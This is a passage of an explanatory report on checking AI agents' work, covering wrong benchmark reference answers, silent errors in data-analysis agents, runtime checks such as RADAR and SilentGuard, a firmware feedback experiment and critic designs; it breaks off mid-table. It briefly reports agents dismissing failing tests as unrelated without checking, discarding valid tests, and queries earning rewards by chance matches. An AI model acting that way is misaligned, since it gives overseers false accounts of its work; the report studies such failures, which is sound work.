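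A more lenient checker could also accept wrong answers. For example, if it treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal, it might miss a real error by a factor of 100. To check for this, the researchers had three engineers, who had not seen the checker's verdicts, compare the agent's values with the reference in 50 columns. Only the new checker had accepted 20 of these columns, and the majority judged all 20 equivalent. Both versions had rejected another 15, and the engineers considered at least seven of those equivalent too. The sample is small, but it suggests that the new checker still rejects a good deal of correct work.

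### Why wrong references go unnoticed

A wrong reference query usually runs normally and returns a believable result, whereas an overly strict coding test often produces an error message. Someone who sees that 12.97% of the cards are in French has no obvious reason to suspect that the correct answer is 47.96%. SWE-bench's tests can be checked against the old code and the human-written fix, but there is no similar check for a reference query, because the benchmark takes its expected answer from the query itself.

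A reviewer has to know the data well to find a mistake, and the documentation can be misleading. In one BIRD database, a column shows whether each row describes a school or a school district. The documentation labelled it "unuseful", so the people who wrote the reference queries ignored it and included districts in the answers to questions about schools.

Some wrong reference queries still return the right answer. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two kinds of normal result, recorded as "-" and "+-", but a mistake in how its condition combines them makes it exclude only "-". On BIRD's data, the query returns the same date of birth as it would without the mistake, so running it would not reveal the problem.

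Careful review did not prevent these errors. Two people independently wrote each BIRD query, and an expert reviewed the result. In November 2025, a team released a revised BIRD development set, but Zhou and colleagues found that it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in their sample. The Spider team rewrote many of the benchmark's questions in July 2025. Jin and Zhu estimate that this lowered the share of faulty examples only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six examples.

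When several models' queries disagree with the reference, the reference may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions where all ten systems had passed BIRD's check with queries that gave different results from the reference on another database. The reference was wrong in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two. Zhou and colleagues used this idea to build an automatic auditor that compares the reference with queries from four models. On their random sample, it found 91% of the faulty examples, and 81% of the examples it flagged were faulty. It did worse on errors caused by contradictory data, catching only four of seven in a larger set, because all four models used the same bad data.

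### What a correct answer costs

Jin and colleagues spent three to five hours on each ELT-Bench pipeline, including the technical set-up, or 300 to 500 hours for all 100. They checked every BIRD query they reused and wrote about ten test queries for each data model. Even so, the later audit found 30 columns with values nobody could explain.

Those columns were harder to repair than to find. Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write their own queries for all 30, without seeing the reference values or the auditor's suggestions. On average, a pair of engineers produced the same values for only 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer agreed with the auditor's suggestions for only 36.7%. The researchers removed the columns because any replacement would have been arbitrary.

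An AI reviewer can reduce experts' work but not replace them. Jin and Zhu's reviewing agent cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider. Of the examples it flagged, 83% on BIRD and 89% on Spider had a real error. It also caught 86% of the faulty examples that Arcwise had found. But when Zhu and Choi used the same kind of reviewer on 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, it found only 24.5% of the errors that their experts identified. The difference may be because Arcwise had found mostly the more obvious errors.

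Zhu and Choi's experts first examined each question without seeing the AI reviewer's report, so that it would not limit what they looked for. They then read the report and wrote a correction, and a second expert checked the example again from the start. Of the first corrections, 16.2% failed this second check, and some examples needed four rounds. The experts found at least one error in 61% of the examples and discarded 1.5% because the database did not contain the answer.

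A model trained on the corrected questions scored 11% to 16% higher on corrected versions of Mini-Dev than the same model trained on BIRD's original data. But better references did not stop queries from matching by chance. In a later training run, about a third of the queries that earned a reward were not equivalent to the reference. One query averaged the prices of individual items when the question called for the average order total, and the results matched because each of the customer's orders contained only one item.

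Zhu and Choi reduced the reward for such queries and penalised the model for ignoring the hints. The resulting model scored 93.8% on the fully corrected Mini-Dev, slightly above the 92.96% usually given as human performance on BIRD. The comparison is only rough, because the human score comes from a different set of questions, which may also contain errors.

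## Data analysis with no reference answer: silent errors and runtime checks

A manager who asks an agent a new question about a company's data has no reference answer to check the agent's against, not even a faulty one like those in BIRD. The agent can tell that its code ran, but a query with a missing filter or the wrong column usually runs without an error message too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, add that when an error message appears, it often concerns a later step than the one that caused the problem.

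### A revenue question with two silent errors

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the example of an analyst who wants to know in which region active customers brought in the most revenue on average last quarter, not counting trial accounts. Suppose the company has five active customers, each with one invoice for the quarter:

| Customer | Region | Account | Invoice in euros |
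|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | Paid | 900 |
| Ben | North | Paid | 700 |
| Carla | South | Paid | 1,000 |
| David | South | Paid | 800 |
| Eva | South | Trial | 0 |

The answer is South, with an average of 900 euros against 800 for North. An agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       SUM(i.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id) AS average_revenue
FROM customers AS c
JOIN invoices AS i ON i.customer_id = c.customer_id
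WHERE c.status = 'active'
  AND i.quarter = '2026-Q3'
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY average_revenue DESC;
```

The query does not exclude trial accounts, so it divides South's revenue by three customers instead of two. Suppose also that Ben recently moved, and the customer table has an active row for each of his addresses. The join matches his invoice to both rows and counts the 700 euros twice.

| Mistake | Average for North | Average for South | Answer |
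|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 900 | South |
| Trial account counted | 800 | 600 | North |
| Ben's invoice counted twice | 1,150 | 900 | North |
| Both | 1,150 | 600 | North |

Every version runs without raising an error. If two agents each made a different one of these mistakes, they would still agree that the answer is North.

Duplicate rows can also affect tables built later. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng et al., 2025), a benchmark of 210 data engineering and analysis tasks, describes a pipeline in which one account had two rows marked as the most recent. The pipeline so counted the account's spending as 20,000 instead of 10,000, and the next table gave the company's total as 35,000 instead of 25,000.

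### Checks that need no answer key

An agent can still test whether its figures agree with each other and with the data. The table shows how well some common checks would work on the revenue question.

| Check | What the agent compares | Trial account counted | Ben's invoice counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | Invoices before and after the join | Missed | Caught, because five rows become six |
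| Unique keys | Active rows per customer | Missed | Caught, because Ben has two |
| Reconciling totals | Revenue of all regions and revenue in the accounts | Missed, because both are 3,400 | Caught, because 4,100 is not 3,400 |
| Allowed range | Each average and the smallest and largest invoice | Missed | Caught, because 1,150 is above the largest invoice |
| Units | Currency of each invoice | Missed | Missed |
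| Second route | The same average from the billing team's list of paying customers | Caught | Caught, if the list has no duplicates |

The trial account is harder to catch because the query correctly answers a slightly different question. Computing the answer a second way helps only if the second method does not repeat the mistake. In *SeQLean* (2026), an agent writes two queries for the same request, and the proof checker Lean tests whether they are equivalent. If both queries include trial accounts, they could still pass. The proof can also rely on assumptions that the data's owners supply, such as each customer having only one active row, which Ben's second row would violate.

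Checks are much stronger when an agent only has to copy data, because every copied value should match its source, whereas a calculated result such as an average or a growth rate has no source value to match. In *Schemas That Hold* (2026), agents proposed how to load scientific tables into a database, and ordinary software did the loading. The software reconciled 45.4 million values with the database in every run, and none of the nine planted data errors passed silently.

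*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measured how well such checks work on an analytics agent. The checks looked at, for example, whether a query had applied the required filters and time period, and whether the result was empty or impossible. They rejected none of 140 correct queries. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed on the development questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed on a separate set. All the checks used the same written definitions of the company's metrics, so an error in a definition could pass every one.

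### How RADAR checks each step

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, a harness that runs checks throughout an analysis. A language model decides what the question means and how to answer it. The harness checks whether the model's steps conflict with what it has recorded about the data, but does not judge whether they answer the question.

An analysis goes through four stages:

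1. RADAR records what each file contains, where each piece of information is, and whether it has inspected the whole file or only part of it. The model lists the information the question requires and selects files that seem to contain it.
2. The agent chooses from eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. For a query, it must name the input tables and the result. RADAR records the result's columns and number of rows.
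3. Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with these records. It skips any check for which it lacks the necessary information.
4. When the agent submits an answer, RADAR checks that it has the declared type and includes any required files.

Suppose the agent filters a table for the country "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If the list covers only some of the rows, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might appear in the others.

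Another rule rejects joins that don't specify which rows belong together. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR joined them without specifying matching rows and got 25 rows, with every entry in one ranking paired with every entry in the other. When an agent with RADAR tried the same kind of join, RADAR rejected it before it ran, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

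If a query returns no rows, RADAR lets the agent decide whether an empty result makes sense instead of rejecting the step. The agent receives the result along with information about the filter values and join columns. If a query fails to run, a model can try to repair it, but RADAR discards any repair that uses different data sources from the original.

These rules would not catch either mistake in the revenue query. RADAR could reject a filter for "full" accounts if the only values were "paid" and "trial", but the query omits the filter, so there is no value to check against the data. The join with Ben's duplicate rows specifies how to match customers and invoices, so it satisfies the join rule.

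### Silent errors in 1,054 tasks

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that first describes the available files and then repeatedly has a model verify its work. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. The benchmarks had reference answers for scoring, but the agents had no access to them. The researchers counted the silent errors among the runs that scored zero.

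They also tested RADAR without its exploration of the files, and without its checks, feedback and repairs.

| System | Silent errors | Tasks with no answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 84 |
| RADAR | 289 | 24 |
| RADAR without exploration | 409 | – |
| RADAR without checks, feedback and repairs | 377 | – |

Silent errors fell from 41.8% of delivered answers with DS-STAR to 28.1% with RADAR. RADAR did not achieve this by refusing to answer, since it delivered 60 more answers than DS-STAR. Without exploration, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR, even with its checks in place. An agent that knows little about the files is more likely to choose the wrong ones, and checking its queries cannot make up for that.

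Despite its extra checks, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on KramaBench. It averaged 89 seconds per task and cost $1.16 in model usage for all 104 tasks, while DS-STAR averaged 307 seconds and cost $3.47.

Roughly 70% of the total reduction in errors came from steps that combine or reshape data, where errors fell from 12.4% of delivered answers (about 120) to 3.7% (38). Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% (about 171) to 15.6% (161), and they make up more than half of the 289 errors that remain.

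RADAR therefore still gave a wrong answer without warning on more than a quarter of the tasks. The exact number is uncertain because a wrong reference answer could make a correct result count as a silent error, and a right answer reached by a faulty method would not be counted.

### Correct arithmetic on the wrong records

RADAR's checks can find a conflict between a query and the data, but when an agent chooses the wrong records, the conflict is between the query and the question. In one task described by Lei and colleagues, an agent had to select job records by their education requirements. The data had a column for these requirements, but some were stated in the job descriptions. The agent filtered the column and never searched the descriptions, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838.

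The filter had left out 23% of the relevant records, so even perfect arithmetic would have described the wrong group. Checking row counts and totals would not reveal the error, because the row count would not change unexpectedly during the analysis and the totals for the 9,073 records would reconcile. To notice the problem, someone would have to know that a job description can contain an education requirement and then search for records the filter had missed. The mistake came to light in the benchmark because experts had worked through the analysis beforehand and written down the required steps.

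Choosing the wrong formula can cause similar trouble. In another task, an agent took a simple average of prices when it needed a weighted one. If a shop sells one item for 100 euros and 99 items for 10 euros each, the simple average of the two prices is 55 euros, but customers paid an average of 10.90 euros per item. Both figures lie between the lowest and highest price, so a range check would accept either.

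### Auditing the computation

If an agent states which records and formula it used, the person who asked the question can correct a misunderstanding. Dutta and Moharir propose that agents write an "execution contract" for this purpose. For the revenue question, the contract would include:

- **Customers:** active customers without trial accounts.
- **Join:** customers matched to revenue by customer number.
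- **Grouping:** the customer's region, not the sales office.
- **Formula:** total revenue divided by the number of different customers.

Software can check that the query follows the contract, for example by looking for the filter that excludes trial accounts. If the contract specifies only "active customers", an analyst can spot the missing trial-account exclusion without reading any SQL. Ben's duplicate row would be harder to find this way because the query matches the contract's join and formula exactly and still counts his invoice twice. The agent would also need to check the data.

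An audit can also find correct answers that an agent reached by luck. Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 BIRD questions under three sets of instructions: write the query directly, summarise the steps first, or write a contract first. The model got 20, 22 and 24 answers right, and 35 of those 66 correct answers (11, 13 and 11) came from queries that failed the audit.

The true share of lucky answers is probably lower, because the audit compared each query with BIRD's reference query and sometimes flagged valid queries that used a different method. Many of BIRD's reference queries are also wrong. There were too few correct answers to tell whether writing a contract helped. Outside a benchmark, the audit would have no reference query, so software could compare the agent's query only with the agent's own contract.

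### Testing a conclusion on shuffled data

Agents are sometimes asked whether data support a conclusion, and there may be many reasonable ways to find out. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) test agents' conclusions by creating data for which the answer is known. They shuffle each column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns. If an agent still finds the effect it was asked about, its conclusion does not come from the data.

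The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. It ran 100 analyses on the original data and 100 on shuffled data, each time rating its answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The runs included changes that should not affect a careful analyst, such as an irrelevant extra column or a statement that the user expected a yes.

A positive conclusion passed if the average rating on the original data was reliably above 50 and the ratings overlapped little with those for shuffled data. Five of the eleven datasets passed. The agent leaned towards no on five others. On the last, its average rating was 55.8, but its ratings for the original and shuffled data overlapped too much. A single run could have produced a confident yes on some of the six datasets that did not pass, and the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted how stable its conclusion was.

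This test requires 200 runs per question, and it can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. An agent that always left out the same quarter of the job records could give consistent answers on the real data and still find nothing in the shuffled data.

### When a tool returns the wrong data

An agent can also choose the right records and formula but receive a wrong result from a tool. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studies this problem with a benchmark, ToxicBench. A program runs the agent's tool normally but changes the result before the agent sees it. For example, the tool finds that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the result the agent receives lists Store A with that amount. The original table is unchanged, so the agent could find the right answer by checking the table again.

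In the main experiment, the program changed only the first relevant result. Agents based on a GPT model solved 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when the tools worked properly. When the program changed a result, their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the harness.

Tao and Yin then tested whether telling the agent to verify its answer would help. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, and their control was a plain retry, in which the agent started again without seeing its first answer.

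| Method | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Two attempts with a checklist, the second told to verify | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain retry did at least as well as the instructions to verify because the tools returned correct data after the first change, so a second attempt could succeed even if the agent didn't suspect an error. Automatic scoring may partly explain the low score for verification without a checklist. When people graded a sample of 20 tasks, that method scored 100%, the same as the plain retry.

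Another experiment varied the data available to the agent on its second attempt. With correct data, the agent succeeded in 48 of 48 plain retries and 47 of 48 reviews of its first answer. When the program changed all the relevant values again, both methods failed every time. In a larger set of 1,572 runs, later results could also be wrong. In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer, and in 78 of those 101, every such check had also returned altered data. ToxicBench uses artificial errors and mostly tiny tables, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

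Many real faults repeat. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces that let programs request data). Eleven silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, which in one case was 691 times too large. Repeating the request would give the same wrong count.

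Their harness, SilentGuard, detects this by checking that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. If a catalogue has 400 records and the API ignores the filter, both requests return 400, and the sum is 800.

Detecting the fault was not enough to stop agents from reporting the wrong count. Dip and colleagues tested seven models on tasks with repeated faults:

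| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed a check | 70.1% |
| Gave the warning and allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

Withholding failed counts left the share of correct answers on tasks without faults at 84.9%. On tasks with faults, SilentGuard mostly led agents to report that they could not determine the count, and they seldom found the right one. SilentGuard also cannot detect whether an agent has requested the right records. For example, if an agent fails to exclude trial accounts, the paid and trial accounts still add up to all accounts.

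## How much feedback an agent needs: the firmware experiment

SilentGuard could warn an agent that a count was wrong, but could not give the correct count. Some checks return even less, only "pass" or "fail", while others describe exactly what went wrong. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) tested how much these differences matter by giving seven models the same tasks with four levels of feedback.

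The agents wrote firmware, the software that runs on the small computer inside a device. The researchers simulated both the computer, a common chip called the ESP32, and the equipment it controlled. The firmware receives sensor readings from the equipment and sends back commands, which affect the next readings. Code that looks right can therefore still fail when it runs, for example by reacting too late.

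There were five tasks, from easiest to hardest:

- **Tank:** keep the water level within limits by switching a pump on and off.
- **Heated chamber:** control a heater whose effect lags, so that it sometimes has to switch off early.
- **Pressure vessel:** control a compressor and a vent, and release the pressure whenever the door is open.
- **Mixing tank:** control the water level and the temperature together.
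- **Filter tank:** filter, settle and drain the water in order, and start again if something disturbs the process.

Each agent received a written description of the required behaviour and had up to an hour. Hidden tests decided whether it had succeeded.

| Condition | Tools for testing its own work | Submissions | What the agent learned from the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | One | Nothing |
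| Self-checking | Yes | One | Nothing |
| Pass or fail | Yes | Repeated | Whether the submission passed |
| Detailed | Yes | Repeated | Which checks failed, and how |

With three repetitions of every combination, this made 420 runs.

### A tank controller that passes its own tests

The tank controller must turn the pump on when the level is below 30, turn it off above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It must also turn the pump off if a reading is malformed or if no reading has arrived for more than 1,000 milliseconds.

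Suppose an agent writes this function, which runs each time a reading arrives:

```c
void on_reading(int level) {
    if (level < 30) {
        set_pump(ON);
    } else {
        set_pump(OFF);
    }
}
```

The agent tests it with a level of 25, which should turn the pump on, and a level of 85, which should turn it off. Both tests pass, but the controller is wrong in two situations that the agent did not try:

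| What happens | Pump should be | Pump is | Did the agent test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level is 25 | On | On | Yes |
| The level rises from 25 to 50 | On | **Off** | No |
| The level is 85 | Off | Off | Yes |
| The level falls from 85 to 50 | Off | Off | No |
| The level is 25, then readings stop for two seconds | Off | **On** | No |

The right response to a level of 50 depends on whether the pump was already running, so only a test with a sequence of readings can expose the first mistake. If the pump is initially off, a test that sends 50 to a newly started controller will pass. The second mistake is more dangerous. The function runs only when a reading arrives, so it cannot detect that readings have stopped. If the sensor breaks while the pump is on, the pump keeps running and the tank may overflow.

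García-Carrasco and colleagues call such results "false greens", meaning that the agent's own tests accept incorrect work. They give the middle band and the timeout as examples of what an agent can miss.

Testing more situations does not help if the tests repeat the agent's misreading of the description, such as by expecting the pump always to be off between 30 and 80. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that separate agents can repeat the same mistake if the one writing the tests reads the other's code or reasoning.

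*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in engineering simulations. In 71 failed submissions (28.5%), the agent's code and the calculations it used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In one task about how a material hardens, Kimi K3 misinterpreted the same parameter in both.

### What each level of feedback added

The table shows how many of 15 runs passed in each condition. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

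| Model | Blind | Self-checking | Pass or fail | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All models (of 105)** | **37** | **39** | **48** | **56** |

The conditions help separate three abilities. The blind condition mostly measures whether a model can write correct code from a description. GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 blind runs, so feedback could add little.

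In the self-checking condition, a model must also build its own useful checks. Giving models the tools to do this produced only two more passes across all seven models. Models that ran more tests did not necessarily pass more often. The 9B model ran its own tests about 38 times per attempt and passed 2 of 15 runs, while gpt-5.4 ran them about three times and passed 14.

The detailed condition shows whether a model can repair its code when told what is wrong. The 35B model passed four runs blind, four with self-checking, eight with a bare verdict and ten with details. It could often fix a fault that its own tests had not revealed. The 9B model gained almost nothing from a bare verdict but passed seven runs with details. The 2B model never passed, and it submitted code in only 8 of its 60 runs, so it rarely received feedback.

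The two conditions with feedback also allowed repeated submissions, so some of the gain may come from having more chances to pass. It is also unclear whether the self-checking condition was limited to one submission, because the paper reports an average of 6.6 hidden evaluations per run in that condition for the 9B model and 12.7 for the 4B model.

### What 15 runs can show

Fifteen runs per condition can reliably detect only very large differences. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two conditions, the study would usually need that difference to be about 44 to 49 percentage points, or roughly seven runs. The 35B model's rise from four passes to ten is smaller, at 40 points. By an exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if feedback made no difference.

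Smaller differences deserve little weight. Gpt-5.4-mini did best with a bare verdict, but with only one more pass than it got with details. In the self-checking condition, the 27B model also beat gpt-5.4-mini by only one pass, nine to eight.

Two findings are more secure. GPT-5.4 did far better than the smallest models in every condition. Across all the models, detailed feedback with repeated submissions led to 56 passes, compared with 39 for self-checking, and no model did worse with the feedback than with self-checking. The study found no evidence that self-checking helped, but it was too small to rule out a benefit of around ten points.

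All seven models are now weaker than the strongest available, which might solve nearly all of the five tasks without feedback. The simulated equipment was also simpler than real devices, which can have noisy sensors and communication delays. *LoopHIL* (2026) instead gives agents real radio hardware and measuring instruments, along with software that identifies the faulty device.

### Agents' own tests in larger projects

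Studies of larger software projects also suggest that passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in two to ten stages. The last test the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing self-test therefore multiplied the odds that the code was correct by only about 1.1, compared with 1.9 for GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on SWE-bench patches.

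Unfair hidden tests do not seem to explain this. Wang and colleagues inspected 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the first expectation the code failed to meet was stated in the specifications or followed from them. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

Agents also ignored many failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, they dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

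An agent can also make the opposite mistake and change correct code to satisfy a wrong test. This seems less common. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), where an agent writes tests and code together, the agent made this mistake or discarded a valid test in less than 10% of failures. In most failures, the code passed the agent's tests but not the hidden ones.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how often six models wrote new test files while working on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

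Many of these files were not really tests. The five models that wrote enough of them to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value automatically. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but the agent still has to notice when a printed value is wrong.

The researchers then asked some models to write more test files and others to write none. GPT-5.2 wrote them in almost every task when asked, but it solved 359 of 500 tasks whether or not it was asked. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write them, a difference that could be due to chance. It also used about half as much input text. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so these results don't show that testing is useless.

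### A bare verdict or an explanation

The firmware experiment could not separate the value of a verdict from that of another attempt. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two on short Python problems by comparing five independent attempts with five in which the model saw its earlier code and was told that it had failed. The verdicts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points, but changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

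A bare verdict helped Sonnet, the stronger model, more than it helped Qwen3 Coder Flash, possibly because it leaves the model to find the fault itself. Qwen resubmitted the code that had just failed, unchanged, in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet never did.

However, the strongest model does not always gain the most from feedback. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten newer models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. In one condition, the agent received no feedback. In the other, if verification failed, the agent was told only that it had failed and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of chains in which the final code passed every hidden test.

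| Model | No feedback | "Verification failed" and one repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% |

The models that scored highest and lowest without feedback gained about the same amount, while GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only one. A model's score without feedback is therefore a poor predictor of how much a verdict will help it.

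Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when they gave only a pass-or-fail verdict. Four rounds of such verdicts raised this only to 28.8%. But naming the failing tests also led to more new damage. Opus 5.5 broke a test that had to keep passing in 12.0% of rounds when it knew which tests had failed, compared with 7.2% when it didn't.

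In a further experiment on 100 chains, false rejections cancelled the benefit of feedback. Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the chains with no feedback, 76% with accurate verdicts, and 67% when the checker also rejected half of the correct submissions.

### When the agent cannot know the rule

In the firmware tasks, the description stated every requirement that the hidden tests enforced, so a strong enough model could succeed without feedback. But many software projects also have rules that neither the request nor the code reveals. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed code changes. Most of the defects broke such a rule, such as one about which parts of a program may use each other. Claude agents either reviewed the changes alone or received findings from an automatic checker that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair.

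| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

A run counted as repaired only if the code also compiled and kept its new feature. The findings helped the largest model as much as the smallest, because greater skill does not give a model access to an unwritten rule. When the defect was visible in the code, all three models repaired it without help in at least 14 of 15 runs.

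Wynter's company sells the checker, and the defects were ones the checker could detect, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary code. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, so those without the checker's findings had little feedback. Even so, Sonnet with the findings repaired the code in twice as many runs as the larger Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

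## When to check and who should: seventeen designs for a coding agent's loop

Findings like those Wynter's agents received are useful only if they arrive while an agent can still act on them. Whoever builds the harness has to decide when to check the work, who should check it and when to end the loop.

### A goal, a check and a limit

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents as brute-force tools that suit problems with a clear measure of success and a lot of tedious trial and error. If a database query is slow, for example, an agent can add an index, time the query, remove the index and try another. Willison also recommends a tight spending limit. To find out why an application was slow to start, he gave Claude Code access to a hosting account with a $5 budget.

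Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have a command, `/goal`, that keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition. Codex also stops when it runs out of its token budget, as Willison notes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a limit on the number of attempts, such as "stop after 5 tries". Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, gives a fuller example, which uses Lighthouse, a tool that measures the quality of web pages:

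- **Goal:** rewrite the code that loads a page's data until the page scores at least 92 and its largest element appears in under 1.8 seconds.
- **Check:** read both figures from Lighthouse's output.
- **Constraint:** do not change how other code uses the rewritten functions.
- **No progress:** give up if two turns in a row improve neither figure.
- **Limit:** stop after 10 turns.

In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or cannot meet it. It does not run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises developers to choose a condition that the agent's own output can show has been met, such as a test result. Osmani warns that the second model does not judge the quality of the work. If the agent's tests cover too little, the model's only information is that they passed.

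### Four layers of checks

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to an agent's loop. It tested seven models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents use a command line for jobs such as setting up a web server, and on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model was meant to attempt every task three times with each design. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

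The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without added checks.

| Added check | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
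| Completion gates that request a check | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | – | – |
| Completion gates that reject the work | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| A separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The initial instructions told the agent to run its work the way a user would, read the output and fix any faults. They worked better in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, than in the user's request.

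The reminders repeated this advice up to four times, either after each edit or every third turn. Without reminders, agents ran a recognisable check between edits only 6% to 14% of the time. With reminders, they wrote 7% to 25% less text on average, which helps explain the low cost.

A completion gate acts when the agent tries to finish. Some gates sent the agent a request to reread its changes or run its work. Others sent a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although the harness had run no such check. The harness sent this message once, whether the work was right or wrong, and accepted the agent's next attempt to finish. Depending on the model, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps after this message, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread their changes. Two of the gates also acted once the agent had used 80% of its time.

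The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus. It started in a new conversation and received the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs it also received a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It listed the task's requirements, ran the agent's work to check it against them, and reported any failures without changing the work. The agent then made repairs, and the harness accepted the result without a second review.

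The critic was cheap partly because its model, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs about a sixth as much per token of new input as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the models it reviewed. It still costs twice as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. The figure of 1.00 for SWE-bench is probably a little too low. A critic that starts after the agent has finished cannot lower the cost of the agent's work, so those runs most likely happened to cost less.

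### Should agents avoid checking their own work at the end?

Zhang and colleagues recommend using a critic and advise against asking an agent to check its own work when it finishes, because the gains are small for the cost. The next table compares early rejection, the most successful gate, with a critic that sees the task and the changes, as they recommend.

| Model | Critic, Terminal-Bench | Early rejection, Terminal-Bench | Critic, SWE-bench | Early rejection, SWE-bench |
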